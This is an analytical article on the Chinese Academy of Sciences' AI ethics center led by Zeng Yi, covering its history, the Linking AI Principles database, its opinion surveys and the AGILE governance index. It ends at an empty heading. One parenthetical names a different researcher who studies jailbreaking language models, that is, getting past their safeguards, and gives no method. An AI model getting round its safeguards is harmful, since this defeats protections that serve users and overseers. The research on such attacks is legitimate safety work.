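# The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance (Chinese Academy of Sciences)

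## What is the center, and how is it related to Zeng Yi's other organisations?

The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance is a research group at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA), a state research institute in Beijing. Zeng Yi, a computer scientist at the institute, founded it. The center studies the risks of artificial intelligence and proposed rules for governing it. Its best-known product is Linking AI Principles, an online database, started in 2018, that compares ethical codes for AI from around the world. The group is small, and much of the interest in it comes from Zeng, who has advised the United Nations, the World Health Organization and the Chinese government on AI. He has also founded or led at least five other bodies with similar aims. Their names, staff and publications overlap with the center's, so working out which body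 issued a given document often takes some care.

The codes in the database are usually called AI principles. These are short published lists of values or rules that a government, company or other body says AI should follow, and they rarely have legal force. According to the Berggruen Institute's *Ethics in Digital Governance*, governments, think tanks and technology firms such as Google have been proposing them since 2017, and the widely accepted themes are privacy, safety and transparency. In a slide talk, *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, Zeng (2020) counted at least 76 sets worldwide by the end of October 2020.

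On its website, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance says it aims to ensure that AI develops for the good of "humanity and ecology". It argues for working across borders on the grounds that countries will face some of the same problems with AI and some very different ones, and can learn from each other's social and technical solutions. It lists three research plans. One is to link, synthesise and analyse ethical principles for AI, robots and autonomous systems from around the world, which the database does. Another is to develop governance platforms, which are tools that help AI developers avoid technical and ethical risks. The third is to build technical models of ethical AI, with low risk, high safety and "commonly accepted morality".

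That last plan is the closest to Zeng's own training. He was born in June 1982 and came to CASIA in 2012, according to *曾毅*, his entry in the Chinese online encyclopedia Baidu Baike. His field is brain-inspired AI, the attempt to build machine intelligence by copying how the brain processes information. Several of his papers from the 2010s use spiking neural networks, whose units exchange short pulses as neurons do, to make decisions for drones. Others are about robots that recognise themselves in a mirror.

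As for the turn to ethics, Zeng told an interviewer at Peking University's Yenching Academy that the film *Artificial Intelligence* had influenced him throughout his career. In it, scientists model the human brain to create a machine with emotions. The interview notes in the Yenching Academy's *Zeng Yi* (2025) add that a philosopher's question about humanity's responsibilities towards AI has stayed with him. He did not give up the technical work. BrainCog's *Yi Zeng*, a profile on the site of his brain-inspired AI project, has him running CASIA's Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab as well as being founding director of the center. (Another researcher with the name Yi Zeng, in the United States, works on jailbreaking language models, that is, on getting past their safeguards. They are different people.)

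### Origins, staff and money

The center gives no founding date. The best evidence on how it began is a post on its website dated 24 April 2019, *Establishing a China-UK Initiative for AI Ethics and Governance*. The post introduces the China-UK Research Centre for AI Ethics and Governance, or ChinUK, in nearly the same words that the center now uses about itself.

In 2019 the purpose was to link "Eastern and Western wisdom", represented by China and Britain; in the current text it is to link efforts across the world. "Social good" has become "ecology good". The host is now CASIA, but in 2019 it was the Innovation Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. There were two research plans in 2019, on principles and on technical models, and neither yet covered governance platforms.

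ChinUK formally launched in Beijing on 4 November 2019. According to the center's account of the launch, CASIA's vice-president, Cheng-Lin Liu, exchanged copies of a memorandum of understanding with the philosopher Huw Price of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute. Zeng and Price led ChinUK together. The center now describes it as one of several "efforts" to build networks abroad.

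The center most likely started as the Chinese end of the partnership with Britain, later widened its remit and its name, and kept the partnership as a project. Zeng may instead have planned both from the start and reused the text, but the dates of his biographies slightly favour the first explanation. TU Wien DIGHUM's *Yi Zeng* (a speaker's page at Vienna's technical university) and a profile by the Geneva foundation GESDA both give his ethics post at CASIA as director of the China-UK centre. Both also mention his seat on a UNESCO expert group, which he took up in 2020 according to his own list of roles, BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*, so the older name was still part of his title in 2020 or later. By March 2023 he was signing work as director of the International Research Center.

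The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance lists 21 people on its *Team* page: Zeng as director, seven research fellows, seven student fellows, an academic secretary, and five collaborating fellows at universities abroad. The collaborators include Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who took over from Price as co-director of ChinUK, and Christoph Luetge of the Technical University of Munich. Without the students and foreign collaborators, the center has nine people, all at CASIA. Six of the seven research fellows are also research fellows of ChinUK.

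It is unclear how much of their working time the core staff spend on the center. The center publishes no budget and names no funder, mentioning only "supports from scholars and organizations" in various countries. The core staff have posts at CASIA, so the institute presumably pays their salaries. If so, the center is more a label for part of the institute's work than an organisation with its own income. This is an inference from job titles, as no accounts are public.

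### The other organisations

The center is most easily confused with one that Zeng directed at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a separate research organisation in the same city. Sources give that body different English names. CISS, a centre for international security studies at Tsinghua University, calls it the Research Center on AI Ethics and Governance, which differs from the CASIA center's name by a word or two. GESDA calls it the Research Center on AI Ethics and Safety. The Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, calls it the Research Center for AI Ethics and Sustainable Development and lists Zeng as its founding director.

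These names seem to refer to a single body. It is separate from the CASIA center, since TU Wien DIGHUM's biography lists the China-UK centre at CASIA and the Beijing Academy's center as two directorships. The Academy's center probably dates from about 2019, because the Tsinghua profile mentions it together with a World Economic Forum seat that Zeng held in 2018 and 2019. The biographies name the center but don't describe its work. Its known link to the CASIA center is Zeng, who put both the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Beijing Academy on the title slide of his 2020 talk.

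The center explicitly claims the AI for SDGs Cooperation Network as one of its own efforts, as it does ChinUK, and neither seems to have a separate host institution. The network promotes the use of AI to reach the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the United Nations' targets for ending poverty, protecting the environment and so on. Zeng has been its founding executive chair since 2020. The network's and the center's websites both carried a set of principles on AI and climate action, with Zeng as lead author.

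The Center for Long-term AI, which Zeng also founded, works on the long-term risks and future of AI. It existed by March 2023, but its founding date and host are unclear. Its overlap with the International Research Center can make work hard to attribute. For example, the survey *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) was published on the International Research Center's website. Zeng signed it as a professor at CASIA, deputy director of CASIA's Brain-inspired Intelligence Laboratory, director of the International Research Center and founding director of the Center for Long-term AI. Kang Sun signed only as a research fellow of the Center for Long-term AI, although the International Research Center's team page lists Sun as an assistant professor at CASIA and one of its own fellows. Because it is unclear whether the survey was the International Research Center's work,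 the safest course is to attribute it to Zeng and Sun.

Much of the other material on the site also comes from both the center and another of Zeng's organisations. The center posted the recordings of its 2022 workshop with Cambridge on the Center for Long-term AI's YouTube channel. It also published draft principles on military AI in the name of the Defense AI and Arms Control Network, which Zeng also founded.

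### The newer safety bodies

From 2024, the emphasis shifted to organisations with "safety" in their names. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), of which Zeng is founding dean, existed by September of that year. According to the Liu Chao Lab, a psychology group at Beijing Normal University that works with Zeng, the institute's supervisor is the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology, so it answers to the city, unlike the center. Beijing-AISI says it monitors the risks of AI, evaluates systems, and researches safeguards, ethics and governance. It also says it is building "Safe AI Foundational Models", large general-purpose models with safety designed in.

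The Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment followed. Superalignment means keeping AI that is far more capable than people in line with human intentions. According to the Liu Chao Lab's undated *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*, CASIA leads the laboratory, with Peking University and Beijing Normal University as partners, and the city unveiled it at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing. The laboratory must have existed by 26 April 2025, when SCAI's *Yi ZENG* (2025), a speaker's page for a Singapore conference on AI, listed Zeng as its founding director. The laboratory hopes to support the responsible development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and to guide superintelligence, which would far exceed them, towards "harmonious coexistence with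 humanity". It plans to test its methods on the most advanced models.

The laboratory's first stated objective, to develop "Ethical and Safe AI models and systems", is nearly the same as the center's plan to build ethical AI with low risk and high safety. The work now involves two universities and has a mandate from the city. There is no record of Zeng transferring it from the center to the laboratory, but the technical part of the center's programme and much of its governance work would clearly fit within Zeng's other organisations.

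Zeng's signatures also changed. In *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation*, published on the center's own website, Zeng (2024) called for a global safety framework under the United Nations and listed his role as director of Beijing-AISI first in his signature. The Singapore biography of April 2025 does not mention the center.

AIR Net, an international network of researchers co-chaired by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, began work in late 2025. The Alliance of International Science Organizations (ANSO), a grouping linked to China's Belt and Road programme, supports it. The membership list in AIR Net's *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance* (2025) gives Zeng's affiliations as CASIA and Beijing-AISI. It also lists Dongcheng Zhao, a research fellow on the center's team page, as a senior researcher at Beijing-AISI.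 Three of the center's five foreign collaborators (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Luetge and the philosopher Vincent Müller) have a role in the network, but the center itself is not mentioned. It looks very much as if the people around the center have continued to work together under another name.

Some biographies differ from this account. The Paris Peace Forum's *Zeng Yi* lists him as both director of the center and founding director of Beijing-AISI. *Professor Yi Zeng*, on the website of RAI UK, a British research programme on responsible AI, adds the key laboratory, the Center for Long-term AI and the SDG network. Both biographies may be out of date, since neither is dated and speakers tend to reuse old ones, but they show that Zeng did not present the newer organisations as replacements for the center.

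### The position in 2026

Zeng's main job changed sometime between January and July 2026. In November 2025 the Yenching Academy introduced him as a researcher at CASIA and dean of Beijing-AISI. He had the same two titles on 9 January 2026, when the *People's Daily* published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (彭 and 曾, 2026), a discussion of superintelligence by Peng Fei, a commentator at the paper, and Zeng. By 4 July his listed titles no longer included the CASIA post. 观察者网's *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026), a news report from the World Peace Forum in Beijing, identifies him as a chair professor at Renmin University of China's Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence and dean of Beijing-AISI.

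*乌镇声音｜曾毅：“安全这件事，鱼与熊掌可以兼得”* (邢, 2026), an interview by the news site Guangming Online dated 5 November 2026, again gives Zeng's Renmin title. This time it lists his other title as chair of the World Internet Conference's AI committee.

So he took up the Renmin chair, or at least began using the title, between 9 January and 4 July 2026. No known announcement gives the exact date. He may not have left CASIA completely, because each of these four introductions lists only two of his many posts. The November interview also omits Beijing-AISI, which hardly proves that he has left it. Still, Renmin is now listed first, where CASIA used to be, so he has probably changed his main employer. He could have kept a secondary post at CASIA.

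It is unclear who runs the center. In August 2026 its team page still listed Zeng as director, with CASIA as his affiliation, and named no successor. But the page is out of date, which makes it weaker evidence. It places Müller at the Technical University of Eindhoven, while AIR Net listed him at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg in late 2025, so nobody had updated at least that entry for most of a year.

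The center has not announced that it is closing, but there is little sign of new activity under its own name. In April 2024, the front page of its website showed six posts newer than one about principles for the "symbiosis" of natural life and AI (Zeng uses "symbiosis" for a future society in which humans, other life and advanced AI live together to mutual benefit). By October 2026, that post was at the top of the second page. At ten posts per page, the center had added about four in two and a half years, including Zeng's essay of September 2024. A website is a poor measure of research, and the center's fellows may well be publishing through CASIA or Beijing-AISI. It is also unclear who leads the key laboratory, because CASIA heads it and its founding director now appears in public as a professor at Renmin.

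## How does Linking AI Principles compare ethical codes, and what has it shown?

Linking AI Principles (LAIP) is older than the center's present name. Zeng's list of projects on BrainCog's *Research Interests* page dates it from October 2018, a year before the launch of the partnership with Cambridge. Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018) set out the method in a short paper, *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*. All three gave CASIA as their affiliation and acknowledged support from a research center of China's Ministry of Science and Technology, but they did not mention an ethics center. The International Research Center now lists LAIP first on its *Projects* page.

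### How the method works

Linking AI Principles covers 27 sets of AI principles, 13 from academia and non-profits, 4 from governments and 10 from industry. It leaves out technical standards and the older principles for robots. From each set it uses only the text that bears directly on the principles, usually the titles, with enough commentary to make sense of them.

Next they chose ten topics and picked keywords for each by hand. The lists vary a good deal in length.

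| Topic | Number of keywords | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity | 11 | dignity, education, well-being |
| Collaboration | 4 | partnership, dialogue |
| Share | 5 | equity, inequality |
| Fairness | 5 | justice, bias |
| Transparency | 7 | explainable, audit |
| Privacy | 7 | personal information, informed |
| Security | 5 | cyberattack, confidential |
| Safety | 8 | verification, test, human control |
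| Accountability | 2 | accountability, responsibility |
| AGI and superintelligence | 3 | AGI, superintelligence |

A search for these exact words would miss a code that used slightly different ones, so Linking AI Principles widened each list with word2vec. This method learns from a large body of text which words tend to occur near each other, and turns every word into a long list of numbers called a word vector. Words used in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors. Linking AI Principles used vectors that Google had trained on news.

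To measure how alike two words are, they calculated the cosine similarity of the words' vectors, which is the cosine of the angle between them. For vectors a and b, this is (a · b) / (|a| |b|), the sum of the products of their matching numbers divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. Vectors that point the same way, such as (1, 2) and (2, 4), score 1, and vectors at right angles, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), score 0.

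For each keyword, a program ranked other words by this score. The researchers then found the first word in the ranking that clearly differed in meaning from the keyword, and discarded it and everything below it. They also added some phrases themselves. "Fairness" brought in "fair", "fairer", "unfair" and "unfairness", and "collaboration" brought in six words such as "collaborate" and "collaborative". In both examples the step found little more than other forms of the same word. The cut-off also removes good synonyms that rank just below the first word that doesn't fit.

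A set of principles covers a topic if any word on the widened list appears in it. Topic coverage is the number of topics covered, divided by ten. The Harmonious AI Principles, published in 2018, cover eight of the ten topics, so they score 80% and rank joint seventh out of 27. Linking AI Principles also ranks the sets by how many of the keywords they use. The Harmonious AI Principles came only 16th on that measure, because they touched on many topics without going into much detail.

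The principles of the software company SAP did the opposite, coming tenth on keywords but joint 14th on topics, because they discussed collaboration, fairness, privacy and safety at length but seem to have missed sharing, accountability and AGI. If they missed only those three, they covered seven topics, one fewer than the Harmonious AI Principles. A single use of the word "responsibility" would then have lifted them seven places, to joint seventh, so I would not read much into a set's position in the middle of the topic ranking.

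### Findings and recommendations

One set covered all ten topics, but most did not discuss AGI or superintelligence. Companies wrote a lot about collaboration and less about privacy and security. Governments wrote more about security, but they mentioned accountability less often than the academic and non-profit group did. The difference in accountability was statistically significant in a t-test, which checks whether the gap between two averages is bigger than chance would usually produce.

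To explain the companies' pattern, Linking AI Principles suggests that companies like to bring up collaboration because they benefit from it but may have less of it than academics do, whereas privacy and security are sensitive subjects for them. These explanations are guesses, and the paper words them that way, because word counts can't establish a company's motives.

The groups are also very small. Two of the four government sets came from the same Japanese ministry. The ten industry sets came from only eight companies, because Microsoft and IBM each supplied two, and one of the companies, DeepMind, belonged to Google's parent company. It is also unclear which group some sets belong in. *Artificial Intelligence*, a larger review by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), classed the Partnership on AI and the Information Technology Industry Council as private-sector alliances, but Zeng and colleagues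 put both with academia and non-profits. They put OpenAI with industry, while the *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*, a comparable database run by the German non-profit AlgorithmWatch, lists it under civil society.

Comparing three groups in pairs on ten topics also means running 30 statistical tests. At the usual 5% threshold, one or two of them would be expected to come out significant by chance alone, and the paper mentions no correction for this. The result on accountability may be real, but it is weak evidence at best.

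Zeng and colleagues thought many AI companies had not taken safety seriously, and recommended that academia and industry pay more attention to it. They also recommended that people who write AI principles plan for AGI and superintelligence, even though these seemed a long way off, and move from "human-centered" to "harmonious" principles, which would consider both people and future AI as "cognitive living systems".

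They also argued more broadly that nobody should simply adopt one of the existing sets of principles. Because each is incomplete, they thought it better to link them into a comprehensive framework in which they complement each other. This is hard to reconcile with their own finding that one set covered every topic. In his 2020 slides, Zeng reported that no set covered more than 70% of a list of "finer topics", which fits the argument better, although any set will look incomplete if the list of topics is detailed enough.

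The case for linking is stronger where *Linking AI Principles* describes what is unusual about particular sets. The Montreal Declaration, from the University of Montreal, extends concern to "all sentient creatures". The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence expects an AI to follow its ethical guidelines to become "a member or a quasi-member of society". The engineers' association IEEE wanted AI to remain subordinate to human judgment and control for the foreseeable future. Readers certainly learn more from all three than from any one of them. But the Japanese and IEEE positions are in tension, and linking them doesn't show which to follow. A comprehensive framework would have to choose between them, or at least specify when each applies, and the paper has no procedure for doing either.

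### The authors' own principles

*Linking AI Principles* attributes the Harmonious AI Principles to an "HAIP Initiative" and groups them with academia and non-profits, but they were Zeng's. Heath's (2020) *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics*, a summary of a study by the researcher Danit Gal, names Zeng as their leader. Their web address was on the same CASIA server as his personal home page. So the authors scored principles from their own laboratory without mentioning the connection.

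I doubt that this did much harm to the rankings, because Linking AI Principles places the set 16th on keywords and notes that it is short on detail. The third recommendation is more questionable. It favours harmony between people and AI, which the Harmonious AI Principles promote but none of the ten topics measures. There may be good reasons to favour harmonious design, but they did not come from the data.

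According to Heath, the principles call for mutual respect, empathy and altruism between people and machines. They include the ideas that AI should have privacy and that people should not be biased against machines. This makes them hard to classify with a program that counts words. If the text uses the words "privacy" and "bias", the program counts it as covering privacy and fairness, just as it would a company's promise to protect its customers' data and test its products for discrimination.

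### What word counts leave out

Zeng and colleagues recognized that a word with several meanings could mislead, and gave "race" as an example. In the Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2017, the word refers to an arms race, so it belongs with collaboration. The trade union federation UNI Global Union listed it alongside gender and sexual orientation, where it belongs with fairness. Word2vec gives each word only one vector, so it cannot separate the two meanings.

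"Race" is not one of the hand-picked keywords, and the example does not prove that any score was wrong. But some words on the list seem just as risky. "Informed" counts towards privacy, presumably because of informed consent, but a code might also call for an informed public.

Even when a word is used in the intended sense, a mention may mean very little. One passing reference to safety counts the same toward topic coverage as ten pages of rules about it, and a code that dismissed superintelligence as a fantasy would still count as covering the topic. Longer texts are also more likely to include any given word. The score doesn't measure whether anyone enforces the code. AlgorithmWatch looked for this in 173 guidelines and found that only a few indicated any mechanism for oversight or enforcement.

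Linking AI Principles says that low coverage of a topic may reflect a different emphasis and not neglect. That is reasonable, since one of its 27 sets of principles deals specifically with the transparency and accountability of algorithms, and its writers had little reason to discuss superintelligence. But the paper doesn't keep to this reading. When it recommends more attention to safety, it treats thin coverage by companies as a sign that many don't take the subject seriously. Either may be true in a given case, and finding out requires reading the company's ethical code and looking at what the company does.

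The method takes little effort, and anyone who runs the same word lists on the same texts will get the same results. It is also a decent way to find passages worth reading.

### Comparison with other reviews

Jobin and colleagues used a slower method. They gathered 84 documents, and one researcher read them and attached 3,457 labels to passages. Two researchers then sorted the 1,180 labels that concerned ethical principles into eleven principles. No principle appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half: transparency (73 of the 84), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, or avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47).

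They also found that documents often used the same word to mean different things. For example, some documents named developers as responsible, while others named "institutions" or "industry". The documents also differed on whether an AI could be accountable in the way a person is, or whether only people could be. LAIP would record only that all of these documents cover accountability.

Jobin and colleagues cite the LAIP paper by Zeng's group as an earlier assessment of the field. Zeng's group also covered China, while none of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues reviewed was issued there. Jobin and colleagues did not search in Chinese, and they ended their search in April 2019, a month before the Beijing AI Principles were released.

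A later review, *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022), used LAIP's collection of documents but not its word counts. The team combined LAIP's 90 documents with AlgorithmWatch's 167, removed duplicates and searched for more, ending with 200 documents from 37 countries. Ten researchers read the texts, and the team settled on 17 principles. The paper also summarises an earlier review of 36 documents by Fjeld and colleagues, which found that documents could agree on a principle yet describe it in opposite ways.

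### The platform since 2018

Besides ranking codes, the online platform lets users search for a keyword, or start from one paragraph and list principles from other sets that are close to it in meaning. Users can also compare sets by topic, according to the center's web page about the platform, also called *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*. The platform stores the links between principles in the formats of the Semantic Web, a family of standards for recording how items relate so that programs can follow the connections.

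The collection grew from 27 sets of principles in 2018 to at least 76 by October 2020. It had 90 when Corrêa and colleagues used it, and over 100 by 2025. Growth seems to have slowed a lot after 2020, perhaps because organisations were publishing fewer principles or because the people who run LAIP were adding fewer of them.

It is unclear whether anyone still maintains LAIP. The center lists it among its projects, and BrainCog gives a start date but no end date, but neither page shows a recent update. Such databases are hard to keep going. AlgorithmWatch last updated its inventory in April 2020 and stopped accepting submissions in April 2024, citing a lack of dedicated funding and failed attempts at crowdsourcing. It has kept the inventory online as an archive. LAIP could easily have become an archive too, without an announcement.

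### Does it show that cultures agree?

In *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, Younas (2025), a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argues that ethical values emerge from contact between cultures rather than being fixed within each one. Younas uses LAIP as empirical support, identifying ten recurring themes in its more than 100 sets of principles, including fairness, privacy, sustainability, human dignity and long-term responsibility. Younas takes these themes as evidence of convergence across cultures.

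The themes come from what Younas calls "our own interpretive reading" of LAIP's keyword scheme. The paper does not count how many sets contain each theme, compare countries or run a statistical test. This is a serious weakness. Zeng and colleagues chose the original topics and keywords by hand to find what the codes had in common, so shared themes drawn from that scheme mostly show what its designers were looking for.

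Counting how many documents include each principle might well have changed the list. Jobin and colleagues found sustainability in only 14 of their 84 documents and dignity in 13. On long-term responsibility, the LAIP paper itself criticized most sets of principles for ignoring AGI and superintelligence. Both samples are older and smaller than the one Younas used, so these findings don't refute the claim, but they are a good reason to check it.

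Younas says that cultures accept the same principles as questions worth addressing together, even if they understand them differently. Fairness, for example, might mean equity in a Western code, social harmony in a Confucian one and divine justice in an Islamic one. This is much weaker than agreement on what the principles mean, and Jobin and colleagues' results make it fairly plausible, at least for the richer countries that dominate their sample. It is harder to show that contact between cultures produced this agreement. Younas points out that many codes now refer to one another, but this would also happen if later authors were copying a few influential Western models.

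LAIP's collection could help test whether exchange is producing agreement. If it is, codes from different regions should have grown more alike over time, both in whether they mention fairness or privacy and in how they define them. Influence should also run in more than one direction. Checking this would require dating the codes, sorting them by region and reading the definitions, which is much more work than counting keywords.

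## What else has the center studied?

Linking AI Principles compares what organisations write about AI. The center has also studied what people in China think of AI and how governments manage it, and Zeng has developed a theory of how people should live with it.

### Two opinion surveys

The earlier survey ran from 18 May to 14 July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. It asked whether people could and should build "strong AI", which here covers both AGI and superintelligence. In their March 2023 report, Zeng and Sun credit researchers from both the center and the Center for Long-term AI with helping to design the survey and analyse the results. They put 13 questions online for anyone to answer and shared the link on the messaging app WeChat. After discarding 17 invalid responses, they had 1,032 left.

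About 77% of respondents thought that strong AI should be developed, and 68% thought that it would pose an existential risk to humanity. If nearly everyone answered both questions, at least 45% held both views. The two views can be compatible, because respondents reported only whether they saw a risk, not how large they thought it was. Someone who put the chance of disaster at one in a thousand could have given the same answer as someone who thought it almost certain.

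About 69% thought strong AI could live in harmony with people, and about as many thought people were willing to live in harmony with it. Scholars in the humanities and social sciences were the least likely to support developing strong AI (64%), but the survey included only about 55 of them. It also included 63 people with honours from Chinese AI and computing organisations, who were slightly more likely than the whole sample to favour building strong AI (79%) and to worry about it (72%).

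Zeng and Sun also concluded that their respondents expected strong AI somewhat later than researchers abroad did, but their data don't support this. They added up everyone who picked a date, including the open-ended option "after 2120", and got 89%. They then compared this with a foreign survey that reached 90% at around 2109. But their 89% is presumably the share of people who thought strong AI would arrive at all, whatever the year.

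The second survey was a quick response to an event. In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Center for Long-term AI and the CASIA center put an anonymous questionnaire online, and by 4 April they had 566 answers from most of China's provinces. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023) gives these results:

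| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Support a pause for systems more powerful than GPT-4 | 27.4% |
| Support a six-month pause for all large models | 5.7% |
| Oppose a pause | 30.6% |
| Do not believe a pause would be effective | 29.5% |

So a third supported some kind of pause, and almost as many opposed one. The remaining 7% are unexplained. Zeng signed the letter, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a report by MIRI, an American non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The divided result therefore makes it less likely that he and his co-authors shaped the survey to suit his own view.

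A much larger majority, 91%, wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in social services. Even among those who opposed the pause, 83% agreed. In its report, the center treats this as a consensus on how to solve the problem, which goes too far. The question didn't specify what the framework would require, who would enforce it or what it would cost, so respondents had little to object to.

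Americans seem to have been more supportive of a pause. The Jamestown Foundation's *Survey How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI* cites a poll of American adults by the research group Rethink Priorities, in which 51% supported a pause and 25% opposed it. Some of the difference may come from the answer options, since nearly 30% of the Chinese respondents chose one that expressed doubt that a pause would work, which is neither support nor opposition.

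Neither survey's sample represents the Chinese population. In 2021, 29% of respondents worked in AI research or development, and the survey link spread through the researchers' own contacts. The 2023 report doesn't explain how respondents found the questionnaire, but 92% of them already knew about giant AI models. A bigger sample recruited in the same way would have the same problem. The surveys are better evidence about people in or near Chinese AI research, and they show that worry about extinction was common in that group before ChatGPT made the subject popular.

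### The AGILE Index

*AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2024* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2024) scored the AI governance of 14 countries on 39 indicators. The Center for Long-term AI and the CASIA center issued this first edition in February 2024. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) expanded the index to 40 countries and 43 indicators, and Beijing-AISI and the Beijing key laboratory joined as issuers. There seems to be no 2026 edition. A Chinese national science programme funded both editions, and Beijing's science commission helped to fund the second.

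The indicators belong to four groups, which the index calls pillars.

| Pillar | Examples of what it counts |
|---|---|
| Development level | AI papers, patents, data centers, private investment |
| Governance environment | AI incidents (fewer is better), general quality of government |
| Governance instruments | national strategies, laws, standards, international participation |
| Governance effectiveness | public trust, women's share of AI authors, open models, research on governance |

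Some indicators are simple. A country gets 100 points if it has a national AI strategy and 0 if it doesn't. In the 2025 edition, a country gets 100 points for a comprehensive AI law in force, 50 for a published draft and 0 if it only plans to write one.

Counts, such as the number of patents, take more work to convert into a score out of 100. The basic formula is 25 × (x − μ)/σ + 50, where x is the country's figure, μ is the average over all countries and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the figures spread. (Both editions call σ the variance, but the worked example in the first uses the standard deviation.) A country with an average figure gets 50. The index limits scores to between 0 and 100.

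For example, China had 44 important machine-learning systems in the 2024 edition. The average was 32.1 and the standard deviation was 67.0, so the formula gives China a score of 54. The United States had 255 systems, which distorts the scale for everyone else. To correct for this, the index sets aside the highest scorers and rescales the rest in stages, which raises China's score to 65. If the index had scored each country as a percentage of the leader, China would have got 17. The correction helps separate countries with few systems, but it also makes the runners-up look much closer to the United States than they were.

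Where it makes sense, the index also scores the count relative to population or GDP, and averages the two scores. It then averages indicators into dimensions, dimensions into pillars, and pillars into the final score. China came second in 2024 with 68.5, behind the United States (72.3) and just ahead of Singapore (66.4). South Africa was last with 34.4. China's best pillar was effectiveness, where it scored 82, the highest of any country. Its other three pillars must therefore have averaged about 64.

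In 2025 China and the United States swapped places. The high-income countries averaged 58 for governance instruments, against 38 for the others, but scored slightly lower on effectiveness, with 43 against 46.

### Does the index measure good governance?

The index only partly measures how well countries govern AI, and its effectiveness pillar is the weakest part. None of that pillar's indicators measures whether rules reduce harm, for example by checking whether regulators investigate complaints or companies change unsafe products. China scored well partly because over three-quarters of its respondents in an opinion poll said they trusted AI. People may trust AI because their government manages it well or because they hear little about its failures.

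China also did well on the balance of men and women among AI authors, with 1.2 men for each woman. This figure comes from a program that guessed authors' sex from their names, and it couldn't classify about 41% of the Chinese authors. The index assumes that 22.9% of these unclassified authors are women, which raises the ratio to roughly 1.7, still better than in most countries. It isn't obvious what the ratio has to do with the effectiveness of AI governance.

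The figures for governance research depend heavily on the choice of keywords, as those in Linking AI Principles did. In the 2024 edition, 3–4% of AI papers were about governance. In the 2025 edition, the share was 10.4% for 2020 and 14.4% for 2025. Most of this increase must come from the new method, which counts a paper if its title contains a term such as "privacy" or "transparency", so a purely technical paper on encrypting data could easily be included.

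The averaging also produces some odd weights. In the 2025 edition, the number of AI incidents makes up an eighth of a country's total score, because it is the only indicator in one of the two dimensions of its pillar. Having a comprehensive AI law makes up one eighty-fourth, so the incident count matters about ten times as much. The count comes from databases that depend on somebody reporting the incidents, so a country with a free press and many English-language newspapers will probably look more dangerous than one where similar failures stay out of the news.

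These weights cast doubt on the official explanation for the change at the top. Zeng and colleagues attribute the fall of the United States mainly to its more lenient approach to AI legislation, citing the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI. But losing every point for legislation would lower a country's total by only 3.6, and the United States had been 3.8 points ahead. The repeal may have decided a close contest, but other changes must have made it close, and going from 14 countries to 40 altered the averages behind many of the scores. The 2025 edition is also inconsistent about the repeal, since its scoring rules still use the United States as an example of a country that gets 100 for a comprehensive AI law.

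The earlier edition had a looser definition of a national AI law. Its list included India's Information Technology Act of 2000, which covers online activity in general, and a Canadian bill that had not passed. The 2025 rules are clearly better because they exclude general internet laws and give credit for a strategy's implementation plan only if it has measurable targets or specific actions. However, they don't check whether anyone carried out the plan.

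A deeper problem with the index's design is that the final score adds development and governance together instead of measuring how well they match. Zeng explained in Asia News Network's *AI index ranking reflects China’s strength in AI governance* (2024) that the index follows the idea of "matching governance with development". If the other two pillars are equal, a country with 90 points for development and 30 for governance instruments gets the same total as one with these scores reversed, although the first country is the one that should worry the index's designers. The 2025 edition identifies such cases in its text, where it classes Ireland, Israel and New Zealand as "Governance Shortfallers", and I would trust these profiles more than the ranking.

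Other indices have some of the same problems. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which sets out the method of a rival index, says that the index measures the existence and characteristics of governance measures but doesn't directly assess whether they work. According to the accompanying report, *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), a country responsible for serious violations may still score fairly well. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) compared 24 countries and found that they differed most in practical work such as evaluation, reporting, verification and response, which the AGILE Index has few ways to measure.

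Rankings also depend on how an index is built. China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* covers an index linked to Fudan University in Shanghai. That index also compares 40 countries, on capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability, but it puts the United States first and China second. The two Chinese groups disagree about the order, so national loyalty alone can't explain either result.

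*Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), a spin-off of the AGILE framework, covers threats that the main index hardly addresses, such as malicious use, deception and existential risk. ABBL, Luxembourg's banking association, reports that the Center for Long-term AI and the CASIA center published the index in February 2025, and that it found most of the 40 countries poorly prepared for long-term and existential risks.

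### The online tools

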